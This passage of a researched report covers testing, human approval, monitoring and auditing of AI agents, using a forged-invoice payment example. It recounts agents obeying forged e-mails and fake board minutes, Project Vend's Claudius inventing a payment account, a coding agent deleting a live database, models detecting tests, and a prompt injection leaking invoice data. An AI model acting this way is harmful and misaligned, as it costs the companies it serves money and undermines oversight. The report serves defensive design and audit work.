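- Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service tasks, although the newest models broke far fewer rules.

The last finding is the most relevant to an invoice agent, but even a perfect score on 26 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys, which can make a good agent look unreliable. They also did not test deliberate attacks.

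### Attackers and other changes of setting

If 1% of possible forged e-mails fool an agent, a fraudster who tries 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The fraudster can then send the same e-mail to every company that uses the product. The agent may fail almost every time it receives that e-mail, even though its average failure rate in testing was 1%.

Testing only against attackers would be a mistake too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares 336 public reports of agent failures with InjecAgent, a standard collection of prompt-injection tests, and finds that attack-only tests miss failures in which no attacker took part. Rabanser and colleagues mention one such case, in which the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An invoice agent's tests should therefore include duplicate invoices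 and misread amounts as well as forgeries. The Registry can suggest what to test, but its authors warn against reading it as a failure rate, because it contains only the incidents that someone made public. (Their employer sells security products for agents.)

Recent models often identify a task as a possible test, so a test that finds no problems may only show how an agent behaves when a task looks like a test. More tests of the same kind would only measure that behaviour more precisely. Testers can reduce the problem by using copies of real mailboxes and records, but they cannot rule out that a model has detected the test without mentioning it.

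### Anthropic's shopkeeping trials

Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment with an office vending machine, shows in detail how test results can fail to carry over to a new setting. It grew out of a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which models run a vending business. In 2025 the two companies set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where an agent called Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

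Anthropic described the mistakes behind the shop's early losses. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who argued for them. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to the new procedures. It was less impressed by the "CEO" agent, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The employees who were Claudius's customers had also grown tired of pressing it for deals, so the better results probably overstate how much the agent itself had improved.

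Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try both versions in their newsroom. Joanna Stern's account for The Wall Street Journal describes what happened:

1. The older version came first. After nearly 70 journalists gained access, one of them cited a fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging. It set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which it then gave away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.
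2. The improved version took over after a week and at first refused price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the CEO agent's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the improved system, but according to Stern, it happened under the older one. The improved system still failed, much as the invoice agent did, by acting on a document from someone with no authority to issue it.

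The newsroom was an unusually hard setting because the journalists were trying to break the system and the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that Anthropic offers the public. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, so the trials cannot show how much each change helped. But months of improving results with mostly friendly customers did not predict what determined strangers could do within three weeks. The experiments have continued, and in April 2026 Andon Labs opened an AI-run store in San Francisco, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

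### What vendors disclose

Anthropic published its agent's failures in detail, which is rare. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety. They used only public sources, such as documentation and product demos, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four companies made substantive comments.

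As of 31 December 2025:

- 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results.
- 23 had no public information about testing by third parties, and only three had documented tests of this kind.
- Four had a system card (a published account of a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Among the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, those four were also the only ones whose developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Lead author Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agents built on it.

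Developers may have run tests that they did not disclose. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could not find information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze product but published neither the methods nor the results. Eighteen of the 30 agents had programmes that invite outsiders to report security flaws, so outsiders probably do some testing that is never published.

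Vendors also have a legitimate reason to keep some results private, since a working attack is useful to criminals. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends publishing overall figures and cleaned-up records of failures while withholding the attacks. Security therefore does not explain why a vendor would withhold the number of forgeries that succeeded. Without that number, a buyer cannot tell whether a vendor ran 30,000 tests or none.

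The AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026. That edition's figures do not cover Muse or Dots, which came out later.

### Retesting after updates

A published test result describes only one version of an agent. A developer may replace the model, a vendor may rewrite the standing instructions, and a deployer may grant new access. Some deployers may not notice a new model, because products such as Breeze choose the model automatically. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is often untrue of agents.

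Strictly speaking, each change resets the count of clean tests to zero. Few companies could run 30,000 tests after every update, so they need an easier way to check whether a new version is worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends a regression pack, a fixed set of tests run on each version under identical conditions. Testers record the tool versions, settings and scoring method so that they can attribute a different result to the update rather than to a change in the test.

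A regression pack can easily miss a rare fault. If an update raised the rate of wrong payments from 0.1% to 0.5%, 300 tests would still produce no wrong payments about 22% of the time. A vendor may also tune its agent to pass tests it knows in advance. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variants of the tests, for example by renaming data fields or changing the order of a tool's replies. A deployer can also add every real incident to the pack.

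An agent still needs retesting after an upgrade to a better model. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching the same task. An upgrade could therefore raise the share of invoices that an agent handles correctly while making its mistakes harder to predict. Rabanser and colleagues also call for retesting even when nobody has changed the agent, because the databases and tools around it change.

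### Staged release

Since no affordable number of tests can rule out rare failures, a deployer can limit what those failures cost by giving an agent access in stages. The manufacturer might proceed like this:

1. The agent works on a copy of the accounts with no real money.
2. It reads real invoices and proposes payments, but clerks decide independently and compare the results.
3. It makes real payments of up to $500, only to accounts that have been on file for a year.
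4. The limit rises, but a clerk still telephones the supplier about any change of bank details.

At a 1% failure rate, about ten of 1,000 payments at the third stage would be wrong, and together they would cost at most $5,000. Ten wrong payments of $80,000 each would cost $800,000.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a clerk who checks its work, but it is too unreliable to pay suppliers unsupervised. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose similar decision points in each of six phases, from specification to monitoring, though they note that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

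A pilot reveals ordinary mistakes better than it reveals fraud. If the manufacturer receives 200 forged e-mails a year, about 15 arrive in a four-week pilot. An agent that rejects all 15 could still accept up to 18% of forgeries. Fraudsters also have little reason to try hard while payments are capped at $500. The manufacturer should send forgeries of its own, naming a bank account it controls so that it recovers any money the agent pays. Such tests need firm limits on what the agent can reach, because a test can do damage, as in the incident at the AI company Hugging Face, which began in a test.

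Some protections need far fewer tests because they do not depend on how an agent interprets an e-mail. If the payment software blocks transfers to any account number that changed in the past week, a programmer can inspect that rule and try it on a few cases. The rule works equally well against a forgery that no tester thought of, as long as the agent cannot switch it off.

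## Human approval and monitoring while an agent works

When software holds back a payment, a person usually has to release or refuse it. Companies also ask people to approve actions that no rule has blocked, to watch agents at work and to check the results later. These arrangements differ in what the person must know, how quickly they must decide and which mistakes they can still correct.

### Approval, supervision and review

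When a person must approve each action, the agent proposes a step and waits for them to accept it. When a person supervises, the agent proceeds while they watch, and they can interrupt it. When a person reviews the finished work, they correct what they can.

An action that needs approval does not happen if the person does nothing, whereas a supervised action goes ahead unless the person stops it. A prompt that accepts itself after 60 seconds is therefore supervision, even if its button is labelled "Approve". A clerk who looks through the payment queue an hour before the bank collects it is also supervising, but one who looks an hour after the collection is reviewing.

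| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time needed | Whether the action can be undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | What the user wanted, and what this step will do in combination with earlier ones | Enough for every single decision, while the agent waits | Irrelevant, because nothing has happened yet |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | What normal work looks like and what the agent is doing now | Constant attention, and a reaction before the next step finishes | The person can prevent later steps but not finished ones |
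| Review afterwards | What actually happened, preferably from records the agent did not write | The reviewer chooses when, up to the point where correction becomes impossible | It must be reversible, or the reviewer can only limit further damage |

In the payment example, a clerk asked to approve the new account number could check whether the supplier had really changed banks by telephoning, but not by reading the approval prompt. A clerk asked to approve the payment would see a regular supplier, a genuine invoice and the right amount. A reviewer that evening could restore the old account number in a minute, but the bank might not recover the money. If the agent had to wait a day between changing an account and paying into it, the evening review would happen in time to stop the payment.

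Supervision also requires a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their Index. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously but have no documented stop option. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment, which is disruptive when the customer just wants to check one suspicious payment. Twelve of the 30 offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach their usage limit. Some of these products may have controls that their makers don't describe publicly.

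### The arithmetic of approving everything

Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks for 2,000 approvals a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each. The reviews take nearly 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. If the agent errs three times in 1,000, six of the day's requests are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of them lets three errors a day through.

On average, the clerk would see one wrong request in every 333, or about one every 2 hours and 47 minutes of reviewing. Doubling the time per request would double the cost, and it would help only if the clerk missed errors because of haste, not because the screen lacked the relevant fact.

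These conditions favour automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system because it is usually right. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this bias is a predictable response to real reliability, and training alone cannot cure it. When a system is right 99.7% of the time, as in this example, doubting any one of its requests can feel irrational.

Approving everything scores better than careful review on one common measure, the share of correct decisions. A clerk who approves everything makes six wrong decisions a day. A careful clerk who catches three of the six errors but also refuses 1% of the correct requests makes about 23. The careful clerk is still far more useful if a wrong refusal leads to a telephone call and a wrong approval costs $80,000. A manager who scores reviewers by speed or by the share of correct decisions will reward the clerk who approves everything.

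Many users react to constant prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often switching prompts off causes harm.

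### What people approve in experiments

Better approval prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of the screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so only the file's history reveals the problem. Similarly, the only thing wrong with the $80,000 payment was the earlier change of account.

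| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

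Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, because after adjustment the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about four points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused one in seven safe requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved these seven actions 40% of the time. One of the seven was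 a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people may have welcomed, and 88% approved it. The approval rate for the other six was 32%.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, yet felt no less in control than participants who had blocked more. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison with the others is not fully random.

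For short experiments, it is reasonable to assume that a reviewer catches half of all errors. That may be too generous for a clerk who sees one bad request in 333, because problems were much more common in the studies. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's were excessive.

### Watching and interrupting

Usage data suggest that experienced users shift from approving an agent's actions towards supervising its work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

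Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The data don't show how many harmful actions users missed, so it is unclear which reading is right. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users therefore often interrupt to steer the work, which has little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic also sells the product, so it benefits if regulators do not require constant approvals. It concedes that software is unusually easy to test before release, which makes supervision more practical for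 software than for finance.

Live supervision is hard even for people who are trying. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate a screen, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. If an agent can alter a bank account and pay into it within seconds, a supervisor has little time to work out what the two steps mean together.

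Agents can also pause to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when an instruction is vague, but the forged e-mail in the payment example was clear, so an agent that believed it would have had no reason to ask.

### Checking finished work

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent hands work back without a check. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer used Copilot's agent mode in the code editor VS Code between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 893 episodes in which the agent changed code, where an episode is everything between one human prompt and the next. Of these episodes, 23.4% (95% interval 17% to 36%) ended with no independent check after the last change. The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing, and 58% of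 those had no check between the edit and the claim.

The classifier counted running the changed program or opening the changed web page as a check, and it recorded whether a check took place, not whether the code passed. It could not detect tests that the developer ran by hand elsewhere, so the developer may have verified more than the figure shows. The first version of the classifier gave 42%, and the final one gave 25% before a correction for its mistakes. Khan judged those mistakes himself from samples of 30 episodes. Khan and Kumar present the result as a pilot, not as a rate for all developers.

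People can check an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked over the results, but their checks could not reveal defects that had no visible symptoms. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web agent that displays its steps. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but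 did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error felt more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, but a reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the bank's record or confirmation from the supplier.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such failures are more than a matter of poor screens. Their argument has four premises:

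1. People must oversee agents while they run, because testing cannot cover every sequence of actions and a check of the output alone misses errors.
2. Current products demand more attention than people have. Users must pursue their own goal, grant permissions and judge safety at once, while the agent produces plans and actions faster than they can read them.
3. Long use of automation erodes the skill and alertness that oversight requires.
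4. Careless approvals may shape future agents, because a developer who treats approval as a sign of success will train agents to produce plans that are easy to wave through.

They conclude that current ways of building and deploying agents damage the human oversight on which those agents depend.

The studies above directly support the claim about attention. The argument that testing has limits is also strong, but software can do some of the monitoring that Mitchell and colleagues assign to people.

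The claim that oversight is getting worse, and not just that it is poor, depends on the erosion of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base this part of their argument on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moment when it fails. They also cite developers who feel distant from the code they review, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence follows the same reviewers of agents over months. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and Hossain and colleagues' about 20, too short to show any decline. Anthropic found that interruptions increase with experience, which is mild evidence against a decline.

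The worry about training is plausible but untested, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. To the suggestion that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, learning how far to trust them, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better explanations won't necessarily solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust, as the redesigned display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did. They reject the idea that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary because it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated.

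Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This tests reviewers better than the approval rate does. A manager quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* suspects that people who approve 99% of what an agent proposes are not really reviewing it, but a perfect reviewer of the invoice agent would approve 99.7%. Twenty planted forgeries would distinguish that reviewer from one who never reads the requests.

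### Fewer approvals and random samples

A natural response to Mitchell and colleagues is to ask less of people, and they partly agree, since they recommend keeping human attention for decisions that need judgement. ITPro reports that company executives similarly advise having people examine unusual cases and actions that are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners already care whether they can undo an action as well as whether the agent may take it.

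How much work is saved by requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on the agent's job. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the manufacturer's 2,000 requests would need approval. But nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. A payment agent would need approval more often because it routinely takes irreversible actions.

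Whether an action can be undone is also a poor guide, on its own, to whether it needs approval. Changing an account number is easy to undo, so a filter for irreversible actions would let the change through and pause only the later payment for approval, when the clerk would see nothing wrong. The manufacturer should decide which actions need approval by considering what each one makes possible later, as in ITPro's own invoice example, where changes to bank details go through a separate check outside the agent's control.

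If 40 of the 2,000 daily requests involve a new or changed account, and a clerk spends ten minutes telephoning each supplier, the calls take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A colleague checks a random 5% of the other 1,960 requests at two minutes each, which takes 3 hours and 16 minutes. The total is about ten hours instead of nearly 17, and the most dangerous requests get a check that could expose a forgery.

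However, the plan lets more routine errors through. If these errors occur at the same rate of three in 1,000, between five and six a day would pass, compared with three under full review. The plan makes sense only if those errors are small or recoverable, such as a duplicate payment to an honest supplier.

Checking a random sample prevents few errors but reveals changes in the agent's error rate. At the usual rate, the day's 98 sampled requests have about a 25% chance of including at least one error. If an update made errors ten times as frequent, that chance would rise to about 95%. The Mondaq commentary recommends drawing such samples outside the normal queue so that reviewers cannot guess which items will be checked.

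A second AI model can review actions that people do not. Anthropic built one for Claude Code that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, it mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic recommends it to people who would otherwise turn off all approval prompts, but warns against using it to replace careful human review when the stakes are high. Outside testers have found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents.

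### Rules enforced outside the model

A model that reviews another model can still misjudge a request. Fixed rules in ordinary software, such as the block on recently changed accounts, do not depend on a model's judgement. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a language for such rules. "Deontic" refers to what someone may, must or must not do. In their example of a payments agent, the rules do the following:

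- A prohibition stops the agent from making a high-value payment on its own.
- A permission lets the payment through if a named treasury authority has approved it. A priority rule states that this permission overrides the prohibition.
- An obligation requires the agent to file a report with the US financial-crime agency after certain payments. (In reality, that report applies to large cash transactions.)
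- A dispensation waives the report for customers whom the law exempts.

The software intercepts each action before it takes effect and reduces it to an actor, an operation and a target. It checks these against the rules, then allows or blocks the action. It also blocks any action that no rule permits or that it cannot evaluate because of a fault. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

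This prototype only simulates the check that an approval is genuine. It can register a duty to file a report and raise an alarm if the deadline passes, but it cannot make the agent file. It also does not stop an attacker from misleading the agent. It limits what a misled agent can do, but only against dangers that someone foresaw. The rule on high-value payments might have stopped the $80,000 transfer, but a treasury officer who saw a matching invoice would probably have approved it. A rule requiring a telephone check after any change of account would have addressed the actual fraud.

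Rules also depend on tools being labeled correctly. Yan tested a language model that sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user had banned a category, the system still let through 14% of the tools in that category. A manufacturer with a handful of payment tools can label them by hand, but a consumer agent that connects to hundreds of services cannot rely on hand labeling.

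Hossain and colleagues used a software monitor to catch harmful combinations of steps. It records where each file's contents came from and blocks any action whose result would break the user's original instruction. With one small, older model, the monitor cut successful attacks from 52 to six in 120 test runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when parts of the record were missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. A company under pressure to get its invoices paid might then loosen the rules.

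Joshi and colleagues describe how such loosening happens in finance, as staff relax confirmations and raise limits one at a time until an agent with broad powers still has the controls of a cautious pilot project. They propose treating the limit itself as a rule, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record.

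## Independent audit and certification

A record of who raised an AI agent's payment limit is of little use if only the manager who raised the limit reads it. Customers and regulators usually cannot see such records, so they depend on an auditor to examine them. But companies use the word "audit" loosely, and some of what they call audits would give an outsider almost no information about an agent.

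### The five parts of an audit

An audit needs a subject, criteria, access to evidence, an independent auditor and a conclusion that someone relies on. The table shows what remains when any one of these is missing.

| Part | What it requires | Example without it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The auditor specifies the versions, tools and settings examined | A certificate for "our AI agent" | A finding that may concern a different set-up from the buyer's |
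| Criteria | The auditor compares the subject with requirements that suit it | A security certificate with no criteria for agents | Good evidence about something else, such as password rules |
| Access to evidence | The auditor sees whatever the conclusion depends on, including confidential records | A review of a vendor's public documents | A description of what the vendor publishes |
| Independence | The auditor has no stake in the result | A vendor's self-assessment | Results that may be right, from tests the vendor chose |
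| Conclusion | Someone who was not present can use the finding to make a decision | A penetration test with no published method or result | Private advice to the company that paid for it |

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, such as the unpublished one on HubSpot's Breeze.

The AI Agent Index shows the limits of working without access. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of their 240 safety entries, but vendors may have done safety work that they did not publish.

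### Developer, product and deployment

An auditor can examine the developer, the agent product or one company's deployment of it. In the payment example, these audits would have led to very different findings.

An audit of the developer covers practices such as testing models and protecting them from theft. It would not cover the manufacturer's payment system. An audit of the product could reveal that the agent accepts forged bank details but, like a vendor's own test, would not cover settings that the manufacturer changed later.

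An audit of the deployment would have had the best chance of preventing the loss. An auditor who listed the agent's permissions would have seen that it could both change an account number and pay into that account, and that payments with a matching purchase order needed no approval. The auditor could have found this without testing the agent with a forged e-mail or knowing how the model works. But the audit would have had to take place after the agent gained access to the supplier records and before the payment.

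The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, in July 2026. AIUC argues that a provider's certificates can inform a bank's decision but do not show that the bank has configured its own agent properly. It wants an examiner to record the "operating envelope" of each important deployment, meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules under which the agent may run.

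AIUC would let a bank's own staff audit an agent if they are separate from the team that built it. The bank's board can rely on these auditors' conclusions, but a supplier has less reason to trust them because the auditors and the team they examine have the same employer.

### What the main standards examine

Vendors often answer questions about safety with a list of certificates. The most common ones cover security or management and provide little information about how an agent handles an e-mail.

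| Standard | What the examiner looks at | What it could reveal about the $80,000 payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls, such as those on security | Weak access controls at the vendor |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Conflicting duties, if the manufacturer's accounts system is in scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Whether anyone assessed the agent's risks |
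| AIUC-1 | Controls on a particular agent, and the agent's behaviour in tests | Whether prompt injection works and the agent misuses its tools |

An accountant issues a SOC 2 report under rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, while accredited bodies issue certificates for the two ISO standards. AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

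AIUC accredits outside auditors to assess a company's controls. AIUC itself tests the agent repeatedly and then decides whether to issue the certificate. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this service, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI, the British standards company, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

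In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security specialist Lenny Zeltser considers the AIUC-1 audit report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. Zeltser also warns that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. A buyer should therefore ask for the audit's scope and the latest test results as well as the certificate.

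### Checking one control

Under requirement B006 of the AIUC-1 standard, a company must have safeguards that keep an agent from acting beyond its intended scope and privileges. Joshi and colleagues note that B006 specifies what a company must achieve but not how. The standard gives examples, such as restricting an agent to approved services and raising an alert when it tries to reach others.

For the invoice agent, an auditor might check B006 like this:

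1. The auditor obtains a written list of the systems the agent may use. It includes the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system, but not payroll.
2. The auditor reads the live configuration to see whether the agent's account can reach anything else.
3. A tester tells the agent to open a payroll file. The attempt should fail even if the model tries to comply.
4. The auditor looks for the failed attempt in the log and checks that an alert reached an employee who responded.
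5. The auditor examines a sample of entries from earlier months, in case someone widened the agent's access and narrowed it again before the audit.

The manufacturer's agent could pass every step and still lose the $80,000, because it had permission both to edit supplier records and to make payments. B006 prevents an agent from exceeding its permissions but does not assess whether those permissions are sensible.

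Other parts of AIUC-1 are more relevant to this payment. Requirement D003 calls for checks on the details of each tool call and for caps on transactions. A cap of $100,000 would have let this payment through, but a check that compared the account number with last month's might have stopped it. Human approval for sensitive operations or the separation of duties across systems could also have prevented the loss, but AIUC-1 lists both as optional.

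### What an action log must contain

An auditor who arrives after a loss depends on the action log. The log in the payment example did not show how one event led to the next. To reconstruct the events, it would need these fields:

| Field | Entry in the payment example |
| --- | --- |
| Time and order | The account number changed before the payment |
| Agent and version | The model, standing instructions and settings in use that day |
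| Authority | The employee who set the task, and the permission the agent used |
| Input | The full e-mail and the address that really sent it |
| Action requested | Replace the old account number with the new one |
| Result | The change succeeded, and the bank accepted the payment |
| Rule applied | "Matching purchase order: no approval needed", with the rule's version |
| Human decisions | None |
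| Hand-off | Who sent each message, its identifier, and its exact content as sent and as received |

Logs need separate fields for an agent's request and its result. Khan and Kumar studied coding sessions and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes agents requested never took effect. A log that recorded only requests would have shown all 40 as completed. With payments, the same mistake could lead an auditor to look for a transfer that was never made.

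The table leaves out the model's explanation of why it acted. AIUC advises against treating such explanations as authoritative, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the process that produced its action. An auditor can compare an explanation with the other fields, but should not use it as a substitute for them.

The hand-off field matters when both companies use agents. Suppose the supplier's billing agent sends invoices directly to the manufacturer's agent. If both logs record each message's identifier and content, an auditor can find the genuine invoice in both. The message about the new bank account appears only in the manufacturer's log, which suggests that the supplier never sent it. An opinion piece in Observer describes a case in which a diagnostic agent, a prescribing agent and a pharmacy's agent each keep a log, but none records what passed between them. When the wrong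 medicine arrives, each company can use its own log to show that it wasn't at fault, but the logs don't explain the error.

Time stamps are a poor substitute for a hand-off record. Khan and Kumar traced files between coding sessions and identified 24 pairs in which one session used a file that the other had produced. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs. The typical gap between paired sessions was more than eight days. Matching records across two companies would probably be harder than matching one developer's sessions.

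Detailed logs can expose passwords and other secrets. Khan and Kumar found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. A company can reduce this risk by removing secrets before it stores a record and keeping sensitive documents in a separate archive. It cannot discard the documents, because an auditor would need the forged e-mail to understand why the agent changed the account.

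### Making alterations visible

A log is weak evidence if the company being audited can edit it unnoticed. A tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable, even if it doesn't prevent them.

The usual method relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one digit of an account number produces a different one. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash.

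Suppose a manager deletes the forged e-mail from the log to hide the agent's mistake. The software used the e-mail's fingerprint to help calculate the fingerprint of the next entry, the change of account, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at that entry.

A manager with full control of the log could change an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint, and produce a chain that looks intact. The manufacturer can guard against this by sending the newest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, because a rewritten chain would not match the auditor's copies.

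Joshi and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident logs from append-only logs, in which the software adds entries but never changes old ones. Someone who bypasses the software and edits an append-only log's stored file may leave no trace. The log in their own prototype is append-only, not tamper-evident.

Making a log tamper-evident takes little storage or computing time. Khan and Kumar's hash-chained record took up a fifth of the space of the original transcripts, and their software checked about 126,000 entries a second, so a million entries would take about eight seconds. But a chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, not that the entry was true, so the forged e-mail would pass the check.

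AIUC-1 requires companies to log an agent's activity, but making the log tamper-evident and recording all tool calls and approvals are optional. A certified agent's log may therefore not be enough to settle a dispute over the $80,000.

### Compulsory audits of developers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

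Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. The five parts of an audit appear in the Act as follows:

- **Subject:** The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and related reports, including its internal controls.
- **Criteria:** The developer must follow those rules and its own framework. The auditor applies "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
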